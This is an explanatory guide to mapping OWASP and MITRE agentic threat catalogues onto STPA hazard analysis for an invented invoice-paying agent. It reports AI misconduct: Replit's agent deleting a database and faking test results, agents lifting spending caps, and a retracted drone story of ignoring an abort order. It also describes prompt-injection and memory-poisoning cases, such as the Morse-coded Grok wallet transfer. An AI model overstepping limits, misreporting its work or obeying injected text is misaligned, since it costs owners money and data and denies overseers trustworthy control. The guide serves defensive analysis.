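# Using agentic AI threat catalogues in hazard analysis of tool-using agents

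## Tool-using agents, threats, hazards and losses

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. Tools are ordinary software that can read, write, send, pay or run something. Firms use agents to answer customers, change code, arrange meetings and process invoices. Because an agent acts as well as writes, a mistake or a successful attack can cost money or expose private data before anyone has looked at its output.

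Security specialists deal with this risk by compiling threat catalogues, such as the agentic AI guidance from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation) and MITRE ATLAS (a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems). Safety engineers use hazard analysis, which starts from unacceptable outcomes and works back to the actions that could cause them. Combining the two requires some knowledge of how an agent runs and of a few terms that the two fields use differently.

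### The agent loop

This example uses an invented firm and its payables assistant, an agent that handles supplier invoices. All figures are also invented. The assistant serves 1,200 suppliers and has six tools. It works through a service account (a login for software rather than a person) that is allowed to make payments of up to 20,000 euros each.

| Tool | What a call does |
|---|---|
| read_mail | Fetches messages from the payables mailbox |
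| search_files | Returns documents from the firm's files, such as contracts and old invoices |
| update_vendor | Changes a supplier's record, including its bank details |
| schedule_payment | Puts a payment on the schedule |
| send_email | Sends a message to an address inside or outside the firm |
| write_memory | Saves a note for later runs |

A run might begin when an invoice arrives. Software around the model assembles an input from the firm's standing instructions, a description of the six tools, any saved notes and the task. The model responds with text that is either an answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and values such as a supplier, an account number and an amount. The software executes the call under the service account, adds the result to the input and runs the model again on the longer input. The run ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call in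 it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle of planning, calling and feeding back.

The assistant can change things only through tool calls, such as those that move money or send email, and through what its written answers lead people to do. One call can use the result of another, so calls that are harmless separately can cause harm together. A search_files call that returns a contract is harmless, and so is a send_email call that confirms a payment date, but a search followed by an email can send the contract to a stranger. Doshi and colleagues see more risk in such combinations than in single calls. They cite a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which injected instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish them.

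An agent's memory can carry information from one run to later runs. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for one session, from long-term memory, which persists. The payables assistant has long-term memory through write_memory. If a run in March saves the note "this supplier has changed banks", a run in June can start with that note in its input but no record of the email it came from.

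### Instructions and data in one channel

All of this input reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The firm's instructions, a supplier's email and a saved note differ only in wording, position and the labels around them. This makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, the model treats text in the agent's input as an instruction, although the text's author had no authority to give one. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system.

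Older systems have also failed to keep instructions separate from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares prompt injection with forging control tones on old telephone networks, which carried signalling and speech on the same line, and with buffer overflows, in which input data spills into memory that controls a program. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving signalling to a separate channel. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, and a parameterised query prevents this by keeping the intended command separate from whatever the user enters. Natural language has no grammar that would let a parser make the same separation. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection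 can be.

Role labels give an agent partial protection against instructions hidden in tool output. Developers label each part of the input with a role, such as user or tool output, and train models to use the information in tool output without following instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built classifiers that detect, from a model's internal states, which role the model has assigned to a piece of text. They found that text that sounded like a user's message was mostly represented as one, even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters and role labels as useful but not a hard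 security boundary.

The best recent models nevertheless resist most known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks selected from public competitions. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding on one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. In the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest to a payables assistant's work, the 15-attempt figure rounded to zero. The strongest model from another developer was at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic also warns that a model may resist every attack in a fixed set of known attacks and still fail against a new one. An analyst can reasonably treat successful injection as uncommon, but not impossible, with a well-defended model. The firm may also switch to a different model next year.

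Attackers are already trying to make money from indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In a test described in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026), a security vendor put instructions in the description field of a 0.02 euro transfer to a customer of the digital bank Bunq. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the description entered the model's input and could turn the answer into a phishing message. OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first for the third time running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*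 describes the number of recorded cases as relatively low.

David C concludes that designers should treat the model as a confusable deputy, a program that others can mislead into using its authority on their behalf, and should concentrate on limiting what it can do once misled. To do that, they need to know which actions would cause harm, and hazard analysis is a method for identifying them.

### Threat, vulnerability, unsafe action, hazard and loss

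On 4 May 2026, a user of the social network X obtained 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, from a wallet tied to the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to the press reports behind the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass it on to Bankrbot, an automated trading bot. The decoded message was an order to transfer the tokens, and Bankrbot executed it.

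The threat here was prompt injection, a stranger's text that a model would treat as an order. A threat does damage only if the system has a vulnerability, a weakness that lets the threat succeed. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes a statement from Bankr, the service behind the bot, that whoever controls Grok's account on X controls the wallet. An instruction from Grok therefore counted as an instruction from the wallet's owner, even if someone else had written it.

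Grok's transfer instruction was the unsafe action. Bankrbot routinely handles transfers, but this one was unsafe in context because nobody entitled to the tokens had asked for it. The instruction created a hazard, a system state that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. Here the hazard was a transfer to an outsider's address, ready for signature. The loss occurred when Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the tokens' value at 150,000 to 200,000 dollars, and the AI Incident Database mentions a later return or conversion of linked funds.

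Naming the hazard and the loss separately is useful because a safeguard can still prevent the loss after the hazard occurs. If Bankr had held large transfers until a person confirmed them, the same attack could have caused the hazard without the loss.

Unsafe actions, hazards and losses can occur without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent whose user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but its email to the user's colleagues discloses the appointment. The email is an unsafe action that results in a loss of privacy, and an analysis that looked only for attackers would miss it.

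### STPA and the payables assistant

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method with a long record in aviation and other high-risk fields. Analysts use it to look for unsafe commands in a model of who controls what, including commands that could cause an accident even if nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of the Mars Polar Lander in their handbook on the method. The lander's legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, which engineers expected. The software treated these signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although every part worked as designed.

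The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the purpose. Stakeholders name the losses they will not accept, and the analyst works out which hazards could lead to them. Turning each hazard round gives a constraint, a condition that the system must maintain.
2. Model the control structure, a diagram of controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. Identify unsafe actions, which the handbook calls unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst looks for contexts in which it would create a hazard.
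4. Identify causal scenarios, accounts of how each unsafe action could come about. Wrong feedback, a design error and an attacker's email all belong here.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparative studies, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so this is a proponent's assessment. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) also favours STPA but describes it as labour-intensive and, in its traditional form, poorly suited to teams that release software quickly.

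For the payables assistant, the first step gives four losses: money paid to the wrong party (L1), confidential data disclosed (L2), records corrupted or destroyed (L3) and legitimate payments made late (L4). Four hazards lead to these losses.

| Hazard | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|
| H1: a payment is on the schedule to an account the supplier did not give | L1, L4 |
| H2: a message addressed outside the firm contains confidential data | L2 |
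| H3: a supplier record differs from the verified details | L1, L3, L4 |
| H4: an approved invoice falls due with no payment scheduled | L4 |

H1 leads to L4 as well as L1 because the real supplier is still waiting for its money. H3 leads to L1 because later payments will use the false record.

None of the hazards mentions the model, a tool or an attacker. Leveson and Thomas ask for hazards that describe the state of the whole system, that its designers can influence and that should never occur. "A forged invoice deceives the assistant" doesn't meet these criteria because it is only one of several causes of H1, and an analyst who recorded it as the hazard might never consider a mistyped account number. Leveson and Thomas also advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards. Without such a limit, a list can grow quickly. Hong and colleagues used a language model to help derive hazards for a simple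 app that recommends walking trails, and got 1,159, which they then merged into 50.

Under the constraint for H1, every payment on the schedule must go to an account the supplier provided. The 20,000 euro limit caps the loss from any one payment but does not enforce this constraint, since ten wrong payments of 20,000 euros each would all pass. Because the payment software applies the limit outside the model's control, it is much stronger than a limit that exists only in an agent's instructions. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed policies that users had set and lifted spending caps.

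In the third step, STPA recognises four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to payments.

| Way | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not call schedule_payment for an approved invoice before its due date | H4 |
| Given | The assistant calls schedule_payment with an account number from a forged email | H1 |
| Mistimed or out of order | The assistant calls schedule_payment before staff have verified a supplier's new bank details | H1 |
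| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Staff leave the assistant running after they discover false supplier records | H1 |

The last row has a different controller, the staff, because Leveson and Thomas reserve duration for continuous commands, such as braking, and each of the assistant's six tools performs a single discrete act. The run continues over time, and staff control how long it lasts. They can also end it too early, halfway through a batch of invoices, which would create H4.

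A good description of an unsafe action includes the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. The context matters most. Scheduling a payment is part of the assistant's job, and it becomes unsafe only when, for example, the assistant acts on a forged email or unverified details. STPA includes unsafe actions even when safeguards exist, because it assumes the worst case, in which a safeguard may fail. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) follows the same rule and considers causes and mitigations only after this step.

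The findings then go into a hazard log, which records each hazard's causes, its controls, the evidence that those controls work, and whether the hazard is open or closed. An entry for H1 might list a forged email and a mistyped account number as causes, and a check of each payment against verified bank details as a control. If nobody has tested that check, the evidence field is empty and H1 stays open.

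### Catalogues start from attacks, hazard analyses from losses

OWASP describes threat modelling as analysing a system from an adversarial perspective, and its catalogue suits that purpose. An entry describes something an attacker might do, such as memory poisoning, which is planting false content in an agent's memory. STPA traces every finding back to a loss. Each arrangement works well for its own users, but neither can be used to look up items in the other.

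Memory poisoning is a single catalogue entry, but in the payables assistant it could lead to any of the four hazards. A planted note with a false account number could lead to H1 or, if the assistant copies it into the supplier's record, to H3. A note that a supplier's invoices are on hold could lead to H4, and a note to copy all correspondence to an outside address could lead to H2. The entry's title doesn't indicate which hazard matters most to this firm. Starting from a hazard is no easier. An analyst who wants to know what could cause H4 will not find "late payment" among the attack techniques, and some of the causes, such as a mailbox outage or an invoice that the model overlooks, involve no attack.

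Unsafe actions can link threats to losses. To cause one of the four losses, an attack on the assistant must nearly always make a tool call happen, fail to happen or happen at the wrong time, and STPA's third step lists these events. The exceptions are attacks that work through what the assistant tells the staff, who then give the unsafe command themselves.

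## What the threat catalogues contain and which edition to use

An analyst starting on the payables assistant in December 2026 can draw on four catalogues from two publishers. OWASP has a list of 17 threats to agents and a shorter Top 10 of agentic risks. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS and the older, larger ATT&CK, which covers attacks on computer systems in general. The publishers have issued or revised all four since September 2025. If a hazard analysis cites "ATLAS" or "the OWASP threats" without an edition, a reviewer can't tell which entries the analyst consulted.

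### OWASP's list of agentic threats

OWASP first published *Agentic AI - Threats and Mitigations* on 17 February 2025, with 15 threats numbered T1 to T15. Version 1.1 added two more in December 2025. T16 covers abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). T17 covers the supply chain, meaning harmful models, libraries, tools or updates that the developer unknowingly builds into the agent.

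OWASP gives readers six questions for working out which threats apply. Each "yes" brings in a group of entries.

| Question about the agent | Threats that a "yes" brings in | Payables assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Does it decide its own steps towards a goal? | T6 goal manipulation, T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviours, T8 untraceability | Yes |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning, T5 cascading hallucinations | Yes, through write_memory |
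| Does it act through tools, commands or integrations? | T2 tool misuse, T3 privilege compromise, T4 resource overload, T11 unexpected code execution, T16 protocol abuse, T17 supply chain | Yes, six tools |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing | Yes, a service account |
| Does it need people to do its job? | T10 overwhelmed human reviewers, T15 human manipulation | Yes, staff verify new bank details |
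| Does it rely on several interacting agents? | T12 poisoned agent communication, T13 rogue agents, T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems | No |

Five "yes" answers leave the analyst with 14 of the 17 threats, so this is a coarse filter. T11 stays in because the assistant uses tools, although none of its tools runs code. T16 matters only if the firm connects the tools through a protocol such as MCP. An analyst can drop either, but should write down the reason, because the firm may add a seventh tool next year.

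OWASP spreads each entry over several parts of the document. For T2, a summary table gives the number, name, short description and mitigations. A later chapter has a longer description, a note on how T2 relates to OWASP's list for language-model applications, and six scenarios. In one scenario, an attacker gets a booking agent to reserve 500 seats instead of one. The mitigations appear again in six playbooks, which sort them into preventive, reactive and detective steps. Finally, OWASP applies the threats to three example systems. The third is an agent that processes employees' expense claims, and its T2 example is an invoice that leads the agent to export customer records and email them to an attacker. This is very close to the payables assistant's H2, a message addressed outside the firm that contains confidential data.

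An entry has no field for the loss it could cause and no severity rating, which OWASP handles in a separate scoring system.

Version 1.1 also shows signs of a quick revision. In the threat model chapter, OWASP still writes that supply chain risk adds no new threat, although T17 appears in a table later in the same chapter. The playbook overview assigns T16 to the third and fourth playbooks, but their headings omit it. Someone who looks up controls by heading would conclude that T16 has none.

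### Four entries that are easy to confuse

Several entries could describe the same bad payment, and the differences are in OWASP's wording.

| Entry | OWASP's words | Example in the payables assistant |
|---|---|---|
| T2 tool misuse | "while staying within granted permissions" | A forged invoice leads the assistant to schedule a payment of 15,000 euros, which its account is allowed to make |
| T3 privilege compromise | "weaknesses in permission management" | An administrator raises the account's limit for one urgent payment and forgets to lower it, and an attacker uses the higher limit |
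| T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviours | "without direct malicious input" | The assistant pays an invoice before staff have verified the bank details, because it is trying to avoid a late payment |
| T8 repudiation and untraceability | "insufficient logging or transparency" | Staff find a wrong payment and can't establish which email led to it |

Which controls will work depends on whether the threat is T2 or T3. A review of the service account's permissions would find the forgotten limit, but it would find nothing wrong in the first example, where every permission is as the firm intended. Under T8, a missing record stops the firm from finding out why the money moved, but doesn't itself move any money.

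OWASP describes T7 inconsistently. The short description, quoted above, doesn't mention an attacker. The longer description opens with attackers who exploit prompt injection, and in the expense-claims example an attacker exploits the agent's processing targets to get fraudulent claims through. An analyst who wants T7 to cover failures that nobody provoked should cite the short description and state that they are using T7 in that sense. T8 has a milder version of the same problem. OWASP defines it as a failure of records, but in two of its three scenarios an attacker causes the failure.

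### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP launched its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in the same month as version 1.1. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) describes version 1.1 as a minor update synchronised with the new list. The list's items are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, with the prefix taken from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, and the launch post links six of them to an incident or a published attack. The middle column below pairs each item with the T entries closest to it in name and description, but this isn't an official OWASP mapping.

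| Top 10 item | Nearest T entries | Example in the launch post |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | T6 | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | T2 | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | T3, T9 | none |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | T17 | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | T11 | AutoGPT remote code execution |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | T1 | Gemini memory attack |
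| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | T12, T16 | none |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | T5 | none |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | T15, partly T10 | none |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | T13, partly T7 | Replit |

T4, T8 and T14 have no close equivalent in the Top 10. For the payables assistant, the missing equivalent for T4 matters most. Someone who floods the mailbox with bogus invoices could keep the assistant from reaching the real ones, and an approved invoice would then fall due with no payment scheduled (H4). A team using only the Top 10 would have to identify this scenario on its own.

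The pairing of Top 10 items with T numbers is also inconsistent for real incidents. In the Amazon Q case, an attacker put a destructive prompt into the public code of Amazon's coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly released it to thousands of developers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify this as tool misuse (ASI02), but version 1.1 lists it as the first scenario for supply chain (T17). The second T17 scenario is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a real database and produced false test results to hide the failure. The launch post classifies that incident under rogue agents (ASI10). Both classifications of Amazon Q are defensible, because the prompt arrived through the supply chain and was meant to make the agent misuse its tools. It is harder to see why Replit belongs under supply chain, since OWASP's account mentions no compromised component. An analyst should therefore link each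 Top 10 item directly to an unsafe action rather than through a T number.

### MITRE ATLAS and its agent techniques

MITRE began ATLAS in 2020 with Microsoft and others under the name Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and relaunched it in 2021, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. It follows the structure of ATT&CK. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. ATLAS also includes mitigations and case studies. The data file for version 2026.07, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. Fourteen link to an ATT&CK tactic, and the other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI.

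ATLAS gained its first large set of agent techniques with data version 5.0.0, in autumn 2025. The security firm Zenity, which worked on the release with MITRE, counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques for agents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15, including a form of prompt injection called "Triggered" that Zenity does not count. Several of the names contain RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input.

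| What the attacker gains | Techniques, with sub-techniques in brackets | Example in the payables assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting influence | AI Agent Context Poisoning (Memory, Thread); Modify AI Agent Configuration | An email leads the assistant to save a false note about a supplier |
| Passwords and keys | RAG Credential Harvesting; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | A file search returns an old document with a password in it |
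| Knowledge of the set-up | Discover AI Agent Configuration (Embedded Knowledge, Tool Definitions, Activation Triggers) | An outsider learns that any incoming invoice starts a run |
| Internal data | Data from AI Services (RAG Databases, AI Agent Tools) | A file search returns a supplier's contract |
| A way out for the data | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The assistant emails the contract to a stranger |

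These techniques are mostly about information. None of the 14 specifically covers making an agent pay someone, which is the payables team's first worry. The closest material in ATLAS is a case study that Zenity Labs contributed, in which an attacker intercepts a user's request to Microsoft 365 Copilot for a supplier's bank details and injects a fraudulent response. Zenity Labs presents this as something an outsider can do without a compromised account. An analyst shouldn't count it as a recorded theft.

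MITRE added more agent techniques in 2026. Zenity describes five from the year's first update:

- AI Service API (AML.T0096): attackers hide their traffic in an AI provider's ordinary interface. The model for this entry was SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API.
- AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098): attackers use an agent's tools to search for passwords and keys.
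- AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099): attackers plant content where an agent's tool will fetch it.
- AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100): attackers design web pages that lead a browsing agent to click, copy or download.
- Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101): attackers use an agent's tools to destroy data, which for the payables assistant is L3, records corrupted or destroyed.

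Two MITRE entries have confusingly similar names. In *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, the tool works properly but returns a document that an attacker has planted. In *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110), the attacker has altered the tool itself, for instance by changing its description or redirecting its output. A forged invoice in the payables mailbox is an example of the first. Filtering the contents of emails may help against it but does nothing about an altered read_mail tool.

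### The maturity field

Since version 5.0.0, each ATLAS technique has had a maturity value, which records how strong the evidence for its use is. MITRE defines three:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

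PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, lists context poisoning as demonstrated and tool poisoning as realized. These values are useful to an analyst who has to defend a finding to a sceptical finance director, but they reflect only what has happened somewhere. They don't show how likely the attack is against this firm or how much it would cost. A technique's value can also differ from those of its sub-techniques. In the 2026.07 file, searching open technical databases is listed as demonstrated, while its sub-technique of searching journals and conference proceedings is listed as only feasible.

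MITRE's own file is the best source for the value. PromptRiskDB also displays a "priority score", 83 for context poisoning and 105 for tool poisoning, but the technique records in MITRE's file have no such field. The file has a "platforms" field with "Agentic AI" as one of its values, but this label is of limited use for narrowing the techniques because it also appears on general preparations such as acquiring public datasets.

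### How fast ATLAS changes

ATLAS has grown quickly over the past year. MITRE's notes give the counts for version 5.0.0, Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* quotes the 5.1.0 counts from MITRE's changelog, and the training body EC-Council gives counts from August 2026.

| Edition | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0, autumn 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
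| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 170, probably including sub-techniques | | 35 | 57 |

If the figure of 170 includes sub-techniques, the comparable totals for the earlier editions are 112 and 140, so the list grew by about half between autumn 2025 and August 2026. Much of the growth came from a joint project with firms such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They also report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so version 2026.07 is unlikely to be the latest by December.

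MITRE changed its version labels from numbers such as 5.4.0 to dates such as 2026.05. In the 2026.07 file, only "2026.07" identifies the edition. The file also has a "format-version" of 6.0.0, which describes its layout, and a modification date of 27 May 2026.

### What ATT&CK version 20 added

Before version 20, released on 13 October 2026, ATT&CK had little to do with attacks on AI systems. The AI techniques in version 19 (April 2026) were about attackers who use AI, and the security vendor SCYTHE gives "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services" as examples. For version 20, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in the part of the catalogue that covers company networks, which now has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The release also documents an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*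 (三村, 2026) lists prompt injection and the removal of information by AI agents among the additions.

Prompt injection is therefore now in both MITRE catalogues, but their tactics don't match exactly. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, ATT&CK version 19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. ATLAS 2026.07 still has Defense Evasion as a single tactic, so a crosswalk that joins the two catalogues by tactic will mismatch entries there.

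For the payables assistant, ATT&CK is mainly useful for analysing the systems around the model. An attacker who steals the service account's password can schedule payments without injecting a prompt, and the mailbox and file store have weaknesses unrelated to AI.

### Choosing a source

The four catalogues differ in what they count as one entry.

| Catalogue | One entry is | Example |
|---|---|---|
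| OWASP threats, version 1.1 | a way an agent can be attacked or go wrong, with mitigations and scenarios | T1 Memory Poisoning |
| OWASP Top 10 | one of ten top-ranked risks | ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning |
| MITRE ATLAS | something an adversary does to an AI system in pursuit of a goal | AML.T0080 AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| MITRE ATT&CK | something an adversary does to a computer system in pursuit of a goal | T1018 Remote System Discovery |

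The first three examples overlap heavily but aren't interchangeable. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers instructions planted in a single conversation thread as well as in memory, and ATLAS lists the technique under persistence, the attacker's aim of keeping a foothold. OWASP's T1 also recommends countermeasures, such as recording the source of every memory update.

OWASP's version 1.1 seems the best main list for a hazard analysis of a single agent. It is short enough to go through entry by entry, it includes controls, and its entries T7 and T8 include failures that need no attacker. ATLAS doesn't cover such failures because it is designed to list what adversaries do. It is the better source once the analyst has identified an unsafe action and wants to know how someone could cause it, or whether anyone has. The Top 10 is mainly useful for explaining priorities to managers or quickly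 checking an analysis for large gaps. OWASP prescribes no method for applying its threats and refers readers to MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method based on architectural layers.

For general vocabulary, version 1.1 points to a 2023 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) offers a newer taxonomy, which classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they occur. NIST released it as a draft on 9 November 2026, so the definitions may still change.

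### Checking the evidence behind a scenario

OWASP's longer descriptions contain 66 scenarios. Most involve an unnamed attacker and an unnamed system, and readers will take them as illustrations. A few sound like reports of real events, and those need checking. For example, the fourth scenario under T7 describes a military simulation in which an AI drone "reportedly" treated its operator's order to abort as an obstacle to the mission. OWASP says the result was "unintended lethal actions".

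No such simulation took place. The story comes from a 2023 conference talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force. After it spread through the press, Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. Version 1.1, which appeared more than two years later, still includes the scenario, qualified only by the word "reportedly".

An analyst can grade OWASP's scenarios on the ATLAS maturity scale, with "hypothetical" added below "feasible". The drone scenario would be "hypothetical" and the Grok wallet transfer of May 2026 "realized". Amazon Q is harder to grade because an attacker did get the prompt into a released product, but OWASP's version 1.1 notes that it failed to execute as intended. The launch post for the Top 10 cites the same case as one where agents used legitimate tools destructively, and a reader who saw only that sentence would think the attack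 had worked. The case is strong evidence that a poisoned update can reach users, but weak evidence that the agent would then have followed the prompt.

An analyst can still draw a question from a hypothetical scenario, because STPA considers unsafe actions whether or not anyone has seen them happen. For the payables assistant, the drone story suggests asking whether staff can stop a run even if the model keeps trying to continue. If the stop control works on the software around the model, stopping the run doesn't depend on how the model responds. The analyst can include the question and leave out the drone, since a reviewer who recognises the story may start to doubt the findings next to it.

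### Recording the edition

Each row of the crosswalk should include enough detail for a reviewer to find the same text. A row that uses T7 might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Catalogue and edition | OWASP, *Agentic AI - Threats and Mitigations*, version 1.1, December 2025 |
| Entry | OWASP T7, Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors |
| Words relied on | "without direct malicious input", from the short description |
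| Date read | 5 December 2026 |
| Evidence | No OWASP scenario used; scenario 4 rejected as hypothetical |
| Relevance | The assistant may pay before staff have verified new bank details, to avoid a late payment |

Reviewers need to know which edition an analyst used to understand why a threat is missing from the analysis. Version 1.0 has no supply chain entry, which explains why an analysis based on it might not mention the supply chain. Version 1.1 lists it as T17, so if an analysis based on that version leaves it out, the analyst either judged it irrelevant or overlooked it.

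Threat numbers should be cited with their catalogue's name, because OWASP's T10 and ATT&CK's T1018 look like part of the same series. A name alone is also unreliable, because names can change between versions. In version 5.0.0 of ATLAS, MITRE renamed the technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a search for the old name in the current file may find nothing. OWASP's cross-references to its language-model list, such as LLM06:2025, use the numbering from before the August 2026 edition.

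An analyst who tried to keep up with ATLAS's monthly changes would never finish. It is more practical to use one edition for the whole analysis, and to read all later release notes whenever the firm reviews the hazard log or gives the assistant a new tool.

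## Drawing the system: architecture layers or a control structure

A threat entry is hard to use until the analyst knows which part of the system it affects, so the analysis needs a diagram. Security specialists often draw an agent in layers, which group its components by type, such as models, databases and servers. STPA uses a control structure, which shows what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. Each drawing of the payables assistant shows weaknesses that are hard to see in the other.

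### OWASP's reference architectures

OWASP explains its threats with a reference architecture, a general drawing of the parts that most agents have. The single-agent version has five.

| Part | In the payables assistant |
|---|---|
| An application with an agent built into it | The firm's payables program |
| The agent, which accepts text and other input | The software that assembles the input and runs the loop |
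| One or more models | The language model |
| Services that the agent calls | The six tools and the systems behind them |
| Supporting services, such as long-term memory and document search | The saved notes and the searchable contracts and invoices |

The multi-agent version adds messages between agents and, optionally, an agent that coordinates the others. If the firm split the assistant into one agent that reads invoices and another that schedules payments, false information could also spread through the messages between them. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026) is the newest guide to building either kind of system.

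OWASP points out that most developers build these capabilities into one piece of software. The assistant's loop and its saved notes may therefore run on one server under one login, even though the drawing shows them as two parts.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes each layer and lists typical threats to it.

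| Layer | What it holds | In the payables assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Agent ecosystem | The business applications and users that agents deal with | Payment software, supplier records, mailbox, staff |
| 6 Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all the other layers | The service account's permissions |
| 5 Evaluation and observability | Tools that track performance and detect anomalies | Run logs and alerts |
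| 4 Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud service or machines on which agents run | The firm's server |
| 3 Agent frameworks | The toolkits used to build agents | The software that runs the loop |
| 2 Data operations | Databases, document search and other stored data | Saved notes, contracts, old invoices |
| 1 Foundation models | The core AI model | The language model |

Some components could reasonably go in more than one layer. The mailbox, for example, is a business application, but an analyst could also treat it as a data source and put it in layer 2.

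Huang assumes that firms also use AI agents for security work, and all seven threats listed for layer 6 concern these agents. An analyst won't find an entry there for a payment limit that someone forgot to lower. The closest entries are attacks on an agent's identity and authorisation, in layer 7, and privilege escalation, in a separate list of cross-layer threats.

Cross-layer threats start in one layer and do damage in another. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure an agent runs on and plants false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the model's next update.

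### The assistant as a control structure

In a control structure, commands run down and feedback runs up. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) recommends using interviews and technical documentation to draw one. Hong and colleagues encourage analysts to include non-technical controllers, such as training, human oversight and government regulation. For the payables assistant, four controllers are enough to start with.

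| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Payment software, assistant | Set the payment limit; change the model | A monthly total of payments |
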